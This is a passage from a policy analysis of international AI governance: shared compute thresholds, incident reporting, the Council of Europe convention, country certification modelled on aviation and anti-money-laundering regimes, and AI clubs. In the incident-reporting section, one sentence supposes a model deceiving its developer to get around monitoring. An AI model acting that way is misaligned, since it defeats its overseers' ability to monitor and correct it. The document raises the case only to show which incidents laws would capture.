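Now suppose the company trains a smaller model with 5 × 10^25 operations, which would take about six days on the same chips. The EU's duties for systemic risk still apply, but California's frontier law doesn't cover the model. A shared threshold of 10^25 would require California to cover it too, along with many older and cheaper models, while a shared threshold of 10^26 would mean the EU no longer automatically covered models between 10^25 and 10^26. Either way, a developer could tell before training whether it faced both sets of duties.

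The two governments would also have to count training operations the same way. California adds later fine-tuning to the original training run, so a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations crosses the threshold if its developer uses another 3 × 10^25 to improve it. If the EU counted later training differently, a shared threshold would still cover different models.

A shared threshold would probably matter less for the newest frontier models, many of which exceed both existing thresholds, than for those just behind them. Developers are also learning to get more capability from the same compute, so any fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse guide to capability. The European Commission must update its threshold when necessary to keep up with technical progress. California's Department of Technology must make recommendations on updating the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year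 after that. The EU and California could at least hold these reviews together.

A common incident form would be a smaller commitment for governments. California's reporting system must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The OECD published a longer template with 29 items in 2025. If two governments used the same form, a company would describe an incident once, and officials could tell whether two reports concerned the same event.

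But a reporting form is useful only if developers have to file it, and the two laws require reports of different events. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, California requires no report, because theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice would have to report the theft within five days. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe but causes no harm, California requires a report. The EU probably doesn't, because its definition of a serious incident depends on harm having occurred. Under a shared definition covering both events, each government would learn of incidents it might now miss.

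Deadlines could stay different without much trouble. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law in many respects but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A developer covered by both laws can meet the shorter deadline.

Governments can be reluctant to share even a channel for reporting incidents. The European Commission proposed one EU-wide portal for reporting cybersecurity and data incidents. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, backed a national entry point in each country instead, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The Council also proposed that the EU's cybersecurity agency maintain a central information point. That month American agencies also issued voluntary guidance, made up of ten practices, on handling incidents that happen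 while developers train or test advanced AI.

### A treaty with one ratification

Governments have already tried to write common AI rules for a much larger group of countries. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) collects 13 documents on AI that international and EU bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. The two widest agreements, neither of them legally binding, are UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, with 193 countries, and the OECD's recommendation, with its 38 members and eight other countries.

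The first binding treaty on AI has far fewer participants. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. They must also assess risks and provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has harmed. Each party decides which laws will achieve this, so the convention works as a loosely worded minimum.

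The EU and 20 countries, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, had signed the convention by its second anniversary, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, as Eunews reported. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe and none of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so those three will probably have to come from countries such as Britain, Norway and Ukraine.

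Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments announce what they support. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, uses Jimoh's analysis to explain the delay in ratification. Governments get most of the credit by signing, while ratifying can require a parliamentary vote and new national laws. Once the treaty is in force, a conference of its parties will also start interpreting it and monitoring members, which some governments may be in no hurry to see. Even before ratifying, a signatory is legally bound not to undermine the treaty's purpose.

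The convention also has large exemptions. National defence is outside its scope, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It mostly leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention's biggest gap is its coverage of private companies. Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party can either apply the convention's rules or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database records three signatories' choices. Norway and the EU will apply the rules to private companies, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU says it will do so through the AI Act, which it had already passed, so ratification seems to have changed little for companies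 in Europe. The convention could matter more in a country with no AI law, but no such country has ratified it.

### A common questionnaire

The G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, took a less formal route. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, it started the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 points include testing models before release, reporting incidents and investing in security. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code. Developers answer the same questions about how they identify risks, manage security, govern themselves and mark AI content, and the OECD publishes the answers.

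Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies, had reported by the time the OECD published its first analysis in September 2025. A supporters' group of governments began in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, but joining it doesn't oblige a country to make its developers report.

This harmonises only the form of the reports. Nobody sets a passing answer, and the OECD does not check whether companies do what they describe. Readers can still compare how Google and a smaller firm say they handle the same problem. Governments could make more use of the reports by writing the questionnaire into law, so that a completed report met part of a company's national duty. California's law already comes fairly close to this, because a developer can meet its duty to publish information about a model by including it in a larger document that it would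 have written anyway.

### Bank capital and the 8% rule

Banking offers a longer test of a common minimum. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from rich countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Capital is roughly the money that belongs to a bank's owners, which absorbs losses before depositors are hurt. Supervisors worried that it had fallen too low, and American and British banks complained that Japanese rivals could lend more cheaply because Japan required less capital. The United States and Britain made their own deal in 1987, which put pressure on the other countries to join a common rule.

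Under the weights, a loan to an ordinary company counted in full, so a bank with $100 million of such loans needed $8 million of capital. A home mortgage counted at half its value, so $100 million of mortgages required $4 million. Lending to the government of an OECD country counted as zero.

The accord was not a treaty, and the Committee had no power to punish anyone. Even so, more than 100 countries eventually adopted the 8% ratio, though most had no part in writing it. Among large banks in the countries that wrote it, the average ratio rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. The rule was probably one of several causes, since investors were also demanding stronger banks.

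The accord's weakness was in how banks measured risk. A revised version in 2004 let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. In 2013 the Committee gave 32 banks the same hypothetical loans to assess. The differences in their estimates could move a bank's reported ratio from 10% to anywhere between 8% and 12%, although most banks were within one percentage point. So two banks with the same reported ratio could have noticeably different protection.

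The narrow scope caused trouble too. In 2007 the British mortgage lender Northern Rock raised its dividend after its supervisor let it use the new method, which reduced the capital it needed. Within weeks it ran out of short-term funding and savers queued to withdraw their money. The accord had set no common rule on funding, and the Committee added one after the financial crisis.

Countries have also departed from the later versions. The Committee began reviewing members' rules in 2012 and publishes a grade for each. In 2014 it judged the United States "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, partly because the EU exempted banks from holding capital against some risks in their derivatives trades with ordinary companies. Peer review led other members to change their rules while the reviews were under way, but the EU kept its exemption.

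The United States has diverged as well. In 2019 it allowed mid-sized banks to leave unrealised losses on some of their bonds out of their capital, and one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in March 2023. American regulators proposed their version of the Committee's latest rules that July, then said in 2024 that they would roughly halve the planned increase in capital for the largest banks. Regulatory competition worked against a minimum that everyone had accepted on paper, as the EU postponed its rules on trading risk partly so that its banks would not have to meet them before American ones did.

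Basel lasted because supervisors could state the rule as a number, and every bank already published accounts. AI's 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds only determine which models the rules cover. Nobody has a figure for how safe a model must be that is equivalent to Basel's 8%. The results from 2013 suggest that regulators should agree on how to measure safety before they agree on a figure.

### The same words for different aims

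Some researchers doubt that common rules can mean much between governments with different aims. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China published between 2023 and 2025. All three talk about safety and risk, and the paper examines which other words cluster around these terms.

Their software moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and counted how often two terms fell within it together. They turned the counts into a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

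score = log[p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −log p(x,y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and p(x,y) is the share that contains both. The score is 0 if the two terms appear together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always appear together.

In the EU's texts, the word closest to "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under one name. The EU certifies a product, the United States tries to improve a system's performance, and China manages a service that could disturb social order. On this view, goodwill and technical adjustments are not enough to align the rules, because the rules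 are about different things.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. "Robustness" appears in only 15 of the American windows. Each window is 15 words long, so a word used once appears in 15 successive windows. The main finding about the United States therefore probably depends on a single passage. "Health" is much more frequent in the EU's texts, but "health and safety" is a stock phrase in European law. The American texts also include President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Guo and Zhang caution that official texts may differ from what regulators do, and that their results describe a single point in time.

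Still, the worry is reasonable and does not depend on these scores. If China and the EU agreed that developers must "test models for safety before release", a Chinese regulator might fail a model for discussing a banned political subject while a European regulator passed it, and both could say they had kept the agreement. The Council of Europe's convention carries some of this risk, since its members promise to protect broad values but choose how to do so.

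Governments can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it, if the rule is specific enough. American banks wanted the 8% capital ratio partly to slow down Japanese competitors, while supervisors wanted it to prevent failures, and both could accept the same number. Chinese and European officials could use the same format to record the date of an AI incident, the model involved and the number of people hurt, even if they disagreed about which incidents mattered most.

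Guo and Zhang also recommend "mechanisms of translation" between different regimes instead of universal standards. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) recommends one such mechanism, the "crosswalk", a document that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. The US standards agency NIST and Japan's AI institute have published one for their countries' voluntary guidance. A company can use it to see which Japanese requirements its American paperwork already covers.

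A crosswalk between two sets of rules can show that one lacks a requirement, but it cannot supply the missing rule. Chinese law may have no equivalent of a European right, for example, and European law may have no equivalent of a Chinese duty to protect social stability. A common text on such subjects would probably hide the disagreement, so governments would do better to leave them out of the common rules.

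## Certifying countries instead of companies

Countries that share a rule need to know whether the others enforce it, and need a way to respond if they don't. Basel's reviewers could give the EU a bad grade for its bank rules, but could do nothing when it kept its exemption. Under jurisdictional certification, the international body would audit countries, and those that passed would restrict imports from those that failed.

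Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe how certifying countries could work for AI. Their proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would cover all AI except systems that states build for purposes such as defence and intelligence. They modelled it on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and controls on money laundering.

### The standard and the audit

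Suppose Canada, Japan and eight other countries set up the IAIO. They first agree what each member's law must require. Trager and colleagues suggest licences for training runs above a threshold such as 10^24 operations, for firms that train models with large amounts of compute, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could not rent chips to an unlicensed firm and would have to report customers who train frontier models. The 10^24 threshold already looks far too low, since it is a tenth of the EU's and the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass it in under three hours. Trager and colleagues expected regulators would have to keep adjusting it.

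The standard also has to be precise enough for an auditor to check. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) shows how much similar-looking laws can differ. A law that requires incident reports may or may not specify who receives them, what triggers them, how soon they are due and what happens to a firm that fails to report. If the IAIO checked only whether a country required incident reports, a law that specified none of these details would pass.

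IAIO staff would then check that each country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. National regulators would still license developers, oversee the testing of models and punish violations. If a Japanese developer trained a model without a licence, the IAIO could not fine the developer, but it could withdraw Japan's certificate if Japan did nothing. A country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to inspect its firms, but the country would still have to impose any penalties itself.

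Trager and colleagues leave firms to national regulators partly to protect secrets. An international inspector who saw how OpenAI trains its models could pass the methods to a rival company or government. If only American officials oversee OpenAI, the IAIO's staff don't need to see its methods. This removes much of the risk of leaks during audits, but the IAIO would still need technical knowledge to write good standards. For example, knowing how efficient the newest training methods are helps in choosing a compute threshold. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which restricts the intelligence that governments give it to a few staff bound by confidentiality agreements. They admit that governments would still withhold some information that would benefit the public if shared.

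Keeping the IAIO away from firms also weakens its audits. Auditors who cannot see how a regulator handled a particular developer have to rely more on the country's laws and the regulator's budget and written procedures, which a government can improve without becoming any stricter with developers.

### Closing the market

Certified countries would bar imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The chip ban would be easier to enforce because chips are physical goods, but the American rules of November 2026 show that a government also has to watch who rents chips abroad.

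A customs officer can recognise an aircraft, but cannot tell whether a washing machine's designers used an uncertified chatbot. Trager and colleagues offer timber certification as a comparison, in which auditors trace wood from the forest to the shop, and note that developers can mark digital files to show who made them and whether anyone has altered them. Such marks could identify a copy of a model, but not the advice an engineer got from it.

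Governments also find it hard to keep out online services, but they have more control over developers at home. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that this summer the US government required a licence before most foreigners could use a specialised American model, and that international users could not access a more common model from the same company until 1 July. The company had to obey because it was under American law, but the IAIO's members would be trying to keep out developers whose governments had not joined.

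Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products and say export control systems will have to evolve. Their reply is only partly convincing. Members could enforce a ban on uncertified AI against banks, hospitals and other large customers, which have a lot to lose by breaking the law. This would cut an uncertified developer's income and give its government a reason to seek certification, but it would not keep a dangerous model away from someone determined to use it.

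The bans might also break trade law. The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally prohibits governments from restricting imports through quotas or licences, according to *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026). India lost a case over a rule that tied the parts carmakers could import to the value of their exports.

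Trager and colleagues reply that the treaties allow exceptions for measures that protect life, health or a country's essential security, as long as governments do not use them as cover for arbitrary discrimination. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO panels consider how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Governments do not need scientific consensus, since a WTO ruling on asbestos, cited in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), lets them rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists.

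The closest precedent is probably a United States scheme that barred shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeals judges ruled against the way the United States ran the scheme, partly because it required other countries to adopt essentially the American rules and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. In 2001 they accepted a revised version that required only that other countries' protections be comparably effective.

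A ban on risky AI systems would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a WTO challenge if the IAIO judged countries by results and let any country apply. A ban on every product that uncertified AI had helped make would be much harder to defend, because members could test the products instead. The law differs for online services, where a government's duties depend partly on which markets it has promised to open. A final ruling might take years because the WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019.

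### Making the ban a condition

Import bans are costly for the countries that impose them, so each member may hope that others will impose them instead. Suppose each of the ten members earns $3 million a year from trade with an uncertified country, and each ban puts enough pressure on that country to be worth $1 million a year to every member. If Canada imposes a ban, it loses $3 million and gains $1 million, while the other nine members gain $9 million between them. The group would be $7 million better off, but Canada would be $2 million worse off, so it would do better to wait for someone else to act.

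Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO certify only countries that have written the bans into their own law. Suppose Canada also earns $50 million a year by selling AI products to the other members. If it drops its ban, it saves a net $2 million but loses its certificate and the $50 million. Governments normally have to act together to punish a country that breaks an agreement, but under this rule the punishment would happen unless they acted together to stop it.

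This only works if the IAIO is willing to withdraw a certificate. Members would lose little by shutting out a small country that broke the rule, but shutting out the United States would mean losing American AI products, and their representatives on the IAIO's board might find reasons to delay. Trager and colleagues recognise that the departure of a few large markets could lead others to leave too. The agreement might then collapse, or survive only in a weaker form in which the IAIO asked countries to impose bans but did not require them to. They also expect that founding members would need more political will to accept mandatory bans.

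### A central body with no power over firms

This option creates a central body, but it would have much less power than a single global authority or the agency that OpenAI's founders proposed, because national regulators and customs officers would handle enforcement.

Trager and colleagues think the IAIO would not need a treaty giving it legal powers. It could be a UN agency, a partnership between governments and private organisations, or an independent non-profit like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names. A country that rejected its verdict could keep its own laws, and the country's firms could keep operating at home but would lose sales to members. That loss would grow as more countries joined. If nearly every large market belonged to the IAIO, most exporting countries would have little choice but to meet its minimum standard, which would come close to a global rule.

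### Audits and bans in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, has audited governments' safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors recently used a list of 790 questions on subjects such as laws, staff and inspections. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which auditors find it satisfactory.

Large states accept these audits. By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members, according to ICAO (2025), and that year it audited both China and the United States. But between 2022 and 2024, some governments asked to postpone about 30% of a separate set of ICAO audits on aviation security. ICAO also had unresolved significant safety concerns about six countries, including Russia.

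ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* compares the average scores of 159 countries at two points ten years apart. The overall average rose from 62.5% to 68.7%, but some parts of oversight improved much more than others.

| What the auditors examined | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
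| Licensing and approvals | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Continuing inspections | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Governments have gone beyond paperwork by hiring and training many more qualified people. But they have barely improved at resolving the problems that inspectors find, which probably matters most to passengers. Asian Aviation reported that this was still among the weakest areas in 2025. Among countries that ICAO had audited at least twice under its current system, 50 improved, by about 21 points on average, but 39 got worse, by about 15 points.

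Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. ICAO's audits cannot explain most of that decline, because they began only in 1999. Fatal accidents have also fallen since then, but ICAO acknowledges that better technology and other safety measures contributed.

ICAO cannot stop an airline from flying, but the 1944 Chicago Convention lets each country decide which scheduled international airlines may enter its territory. Since 1992 the United States has used this power to assess other countries' aviation regulators against ICAO's standards. According to FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a small team usually visits for a week, and a country that fails any one of eight elements of oversight goes into Category 2. Under FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*,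 its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones with their own aircraft and crews. Centre for Aviation's *FAA downgrade shows systemic flaws in India’s aviation safety oversight* reports that in early 2014, after the FAA downgraded India, 16 of the 88 countries it had assessed were in Category 2.

Some governments have responded quickly. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023, after American experts visited several times to help (FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023)). Malaysia lost its top rating in 2019, when the FAA made 33 findings against its regulator. The FAA repeated none of them when it reassessed the country in December 2021, but it made 29 new ones, according to ICAO's *The Restoration of Malaysia's Air Safety Rating to Category 1*. Malaysia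 resolved those by July 2022 and regained its rating that October.

These cases are the best evidence that certifying countries can change how regulators work. They also suggest that a moderate penalty may be enough, since Mexican airlines never lost the American routes they already had. The IAIO's members could copy this by letting an uncertified country's developers keep their current customers but not sign new ones, which would be easier to defend at the WTO. But a good rating does not mean that every approval is sound, as the 737 MAX showed.

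### Grey lists and money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing. Teams of foreign experts review each country roughly every ten years. They first examine its laws and then visit to see how well the system works. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" while they carry out a plan to fix them, and keeps a much shorter "black list" for the worst cases.

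The FATF cannot fine anyone, and it has called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that markets enforce the FATF's standards. Banks and investors become wary of a listed country, which makes it harder to raise money there and gives its government a reason to reform.

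Researchers disagree about how much money countries lose when they are listed. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. Case-Ruchala and Nance, in work that began with *FATF blacklists don’t work the way you think they do* (2020), used more complete records of which countries were listed and found no statistically significant link between listing and bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

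The effect is hard to isolate because countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that drive investors away. The Inter-American Development Bank study deals with this partly by comparing flows just before and just after the FATF announces a listing, and finds a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. An effect of about that size seems more believable than 7.6%. The effect may be small because, as Case-Ruchala and Nance argue, banks already consult many other lists and pay companies to assess individual customers, so they learn little from the FATF's list.

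If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right, governments reform because they believe listing will hurt them, whether or not it does. That could help the IAIO at first, but a government that stayed listed without losing much would show others that they could do the same. Members would write the IAIO's bans into their laws, so the bans would not depend on investors' reactions.

Reform has often changed the law but not practice. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Nershi (2024) notes in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* that 96% of states have criminalised money laundering more or less as the FATF asks. But leaked records showed that HSBC's Swiss bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities. Those records date from before the FATF tightened its standards in 2012, so they are weak evidence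 about the current reviews. More worryingly, banks in field experiments often failed to screen customers as the law requires, and wealthy countries were among the worst. The IAIO could run similar tests by sending people who pose as customers to rent chips for an unlicensed training run, and seeing whether the data centre refuses or reports them.

### Who would agree to an audit

In aviation and finance, the United States helped set the standards and used its market to back them, but it has no federal safety law for frontier AI models that the IAIO could audit. If the ten members in the example founded the IAIO without the United States, their rules would require them to bar products that use OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models. They would probably drop the ban or never agree to it.

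Trager and colleagues expect powerful states to disagree about the IAIO and suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, add that the scheme could begin with "just a few major players". Board seats might persuade a government that fears being outvoted, but not one that objects to foreign audits backed by penalties. Starting with a few countries seems workable only if the United States is among them.

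Parts of the idea appear in the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, Macron's proposed condition on market access and Guterres's framework, but none combines audits of national regulators with import bans.

Researchers with no official mandate have begun to grade countries. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, the World Internet Conference's study of 24 countries, sorts them into tiers from S down to D, with no penalty for a low grade. To reach the top tier for AI agents, a country needs rules on what agents may do, human oversight, a way to trace agents' actions and evidence that regulators have acted. The researchers worked from public sources, so they could not test whether a regulator catches violations.

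*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, recommends learning from transport safety but warns against simply copying existing institutions. It argues that AI systems keep changing, act more autonomously and spread across more sectors than older technologies. Because AI changes every few months, the IAIO would have to audit far more often than the FATF, which conducts reviews every ten years.

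## Agreements among only some countries

A scheme that certified countries and barred imports from uncertified ones would be a kind of club, since its members would get benefits denied to outsiders. Most clubs would be simpler, with no international auditors.

If Canada and Japan sign an open declaration promising to test frontier models and publish the results, Brazil can read the results for free and loses nothing by not signing. If they instead form a club, selling advanced chips only to countries that require the tests, Brazil has a reason to join.

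Guey and colleagues use "club" for bodies that admit members who share certain values, such as the G7. Selective membership does not make a group a club in the sense used here, since a country outside the G7 loses very little when its members agree on a voluntary code. A club that imposes heavy penalties on outsiders may admit any country that accepts its rules.

### Why voluntary agreements shrink

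Suppose each of ten countries could require a safety test that costs its own firms $10 million a year and prevents $2 million of damage in each of the ten countries, including its own. If all ten require the test, each country's firms pay $10 million and the country avoids $20 million of damage. But a country that drops the test saves $10 million and suffers only $2 million of extra damage, so it is $8 million better off whatever the others do. Every member has the same reason to leave, so a purely voluntary agreement will tend to shrink until no country requires the test.

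Now suppose the members put a 3% tariff on everything they buy from outsiders. If each country sells $50 million a year to each of the others, and its exporters absorb the tariff, an outsider loses $1.5 million a year for every country in the club. With nine others in the club, leaving costs $13.5 million and saves $8 million, so everyone stays. With only five others, leaving costs $7.5 million, and members start to leave. In this example the club needs at least seven members to last, so the founders have to attract enough trade at the start.

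The economist William Nordhaus modelled this problem for climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He divided the world into 15 regions that could join a club whose members charged an agreed price for carbon dioxide emissions. He tried prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and tariffs on outsiders from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no stable club cut emissions much more than countries would have done alone. At $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in all or nearly all the regions. Higher carbon prices required higher tariffs, and at $100 even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

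Nordhaus's proposed tariff would apply to all of an outsider's exports, not only high-emission ones, because he thought a tariff on the carbon alone would be too small to change governments' decisions. He also wanted governments to amend trade law to allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation. Without that change, the club's members might face tariffs in return.

For AI, the model suggests that a modest penalty could support a modest rule, such as incident reporting, but probably not a rule that makes a country fall behind in AI. Two of Nordhaus's assumptions fit AI badly. In his model, a small tariff usually benefits the countries that impose it, but a country that shuts out the best AI models hurts its own hospitals and programmers. His model also gives outsiders only one club to consider joining, while governments choosing AI partners may have two.

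### Sorting the groupings of 2026

Governments announced or discussed several AI groupings this year. Few of them would pass the test of whether an outsider loses anything.

| Grouping | Does it bind? | Who is outside | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trusted partners" scheme, which the G7 discussed in June | Only a proposal in June | Any country or company the scheme did not approve | Access to the strongest American models |
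| G20's Carolina Principles, by early September | No | Countries that do not endorse them | Nothing |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | No | The United States, China, Britain and France at its launch, though any leader may sign | Nothing |
| Paris Call, 9 November | No | The United States, China, Google and Meta at its launch, though the text is open | Nothing yet |
| Nine-government accord on AI technology and supply chains, reported in November | Unclear | China, and everyone else outside the nine | Possibly technology and supplies |
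| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025 | No charter as of June 2026 | No state that wants to join | Nothing yet |

The Carolina Principles came out of a G20 ministerial meeting that the United States hosted in Chapel Hill. Nair (2026), in *Three Incompatible AI Governance Models Now Have Multilateral Endorsement*, describes them as favouring research, commercialisation and existing rules for each sector over new, broad regulation. Governments that agree to regulate lightly can all follow the principles without making concessions to one another, so no penalty is needed to keep them in. Nair argues that the principles give the American approach international standing beside the European and Chinese ones. That seems overstated, since a government can endorse such principles and still pass an AI law.

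Signatories of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, include the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova and ministers from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that safeguards will need international cooperation because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. But the signatories made no specific commitments to one another. Hindustan Times points out that the text sets no technical thresholds and creates no mandatory testing. The next day President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Countries that stay out, including the United States, face no penalty.

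### What the Paris signatories promised

The Paris Call is more detailed, and companies signed it too. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reproduces the list of signatories that the Canadian prime minister's office published at the launch. It names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups. Global News also counted Japan, which attended the meeting but is not on the list. Later reports give higher totals, probably because others have signed since the launch.

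Five of the six countries had already signed the September appeal, so France was the only government the launch added. It also added companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, now made similar promises to foreign governments. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed only the American accord.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports the promises in the French presidency's statement. Developers of advanced models will publish their systems' capabilities, limits and known risks. They will let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, set up ways to shut them down and strengthen internal oversight. Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

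Both sides will build a common framework for evaluating models, using the work of the network of national AI institutes. The framework will focus on cyberattacks; nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons; and loss of control over AI systems. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. They will also strengthen early warnings about serious incidents and study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for cooperation.

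The repository would be useful, but anyone could use it, so it gives no government a reason to sign. Early warnings could be a reason, because signatories could share them only among themselves. If a developer found that its new model could break into a common type of hospital software, a country that heard a week before the public could fix its hospitals' software first. Governments would value such warnings, and members could easily withhold them from outsiders. But withholding them would leave foreign patients at risk, and attackers might move through unprotected systems abroad into members' own. Giving members warnings a few days early is probably a better reward for signing than never sharing them with outsiders.

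The French presidency gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Macron later suggested at the Bridgetown summit that countries make market access conditional on accepting the Paris principles. This would supply the missing penalty, but no country appears to have adopted it.

### Benefits that members can withhold

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, in June, a few days after the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. They discussed a scheme that would let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use advanced American models to strengthen defences against cyberattacks, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. This was the clearest example this year of a benefit that outsiders would not receive.

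The United States might build a safety club by offering the same early access to any country that required biological-weapons tests and enforced security rules for model weights. Countries such as Canada and Japan would have a strong reason to accept, because their banks and power companies would want to find their own software flaws before someone else did. But the G7 discussed basing access on trust in a partner's security, so approved partners would not have to promise to regulate their own developers.

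The United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The article relays a Financial Times report and does not name the partners or give the terms. If members share technology and supplies that they deny to China, the accord is a club, but not obviously a safety club, because protecting a chip factory from Chinese influence does not make any AI model safer to release.

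Nordhaus's tariff works because an outsider can escape it by changing its policy. If China would be kept out of the accord whatever rules it adopted for its developers, exclusion gives it no reason to adopt any. WAICO, if it keeps to its design, would admit every state without requiring it to accept a particular rule. None of this year's groupings yet combines a safety rule, a benefit for members that follow it, and membership open to outsiders willing to follow it.

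### What countries could do without the United States and China

Most leading frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, so an agreement that included neither country would mostly cover countries that buy the models. Those countries would still have some power over developers. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, including $6 billion from member countries, and the agreement requires a test that costs $100 million a year. The developer would almost certainly pay for the test. If Kenya, where the developer earns $20 million a year, required the same test alone, the developer would lose less by leaving Kenya.

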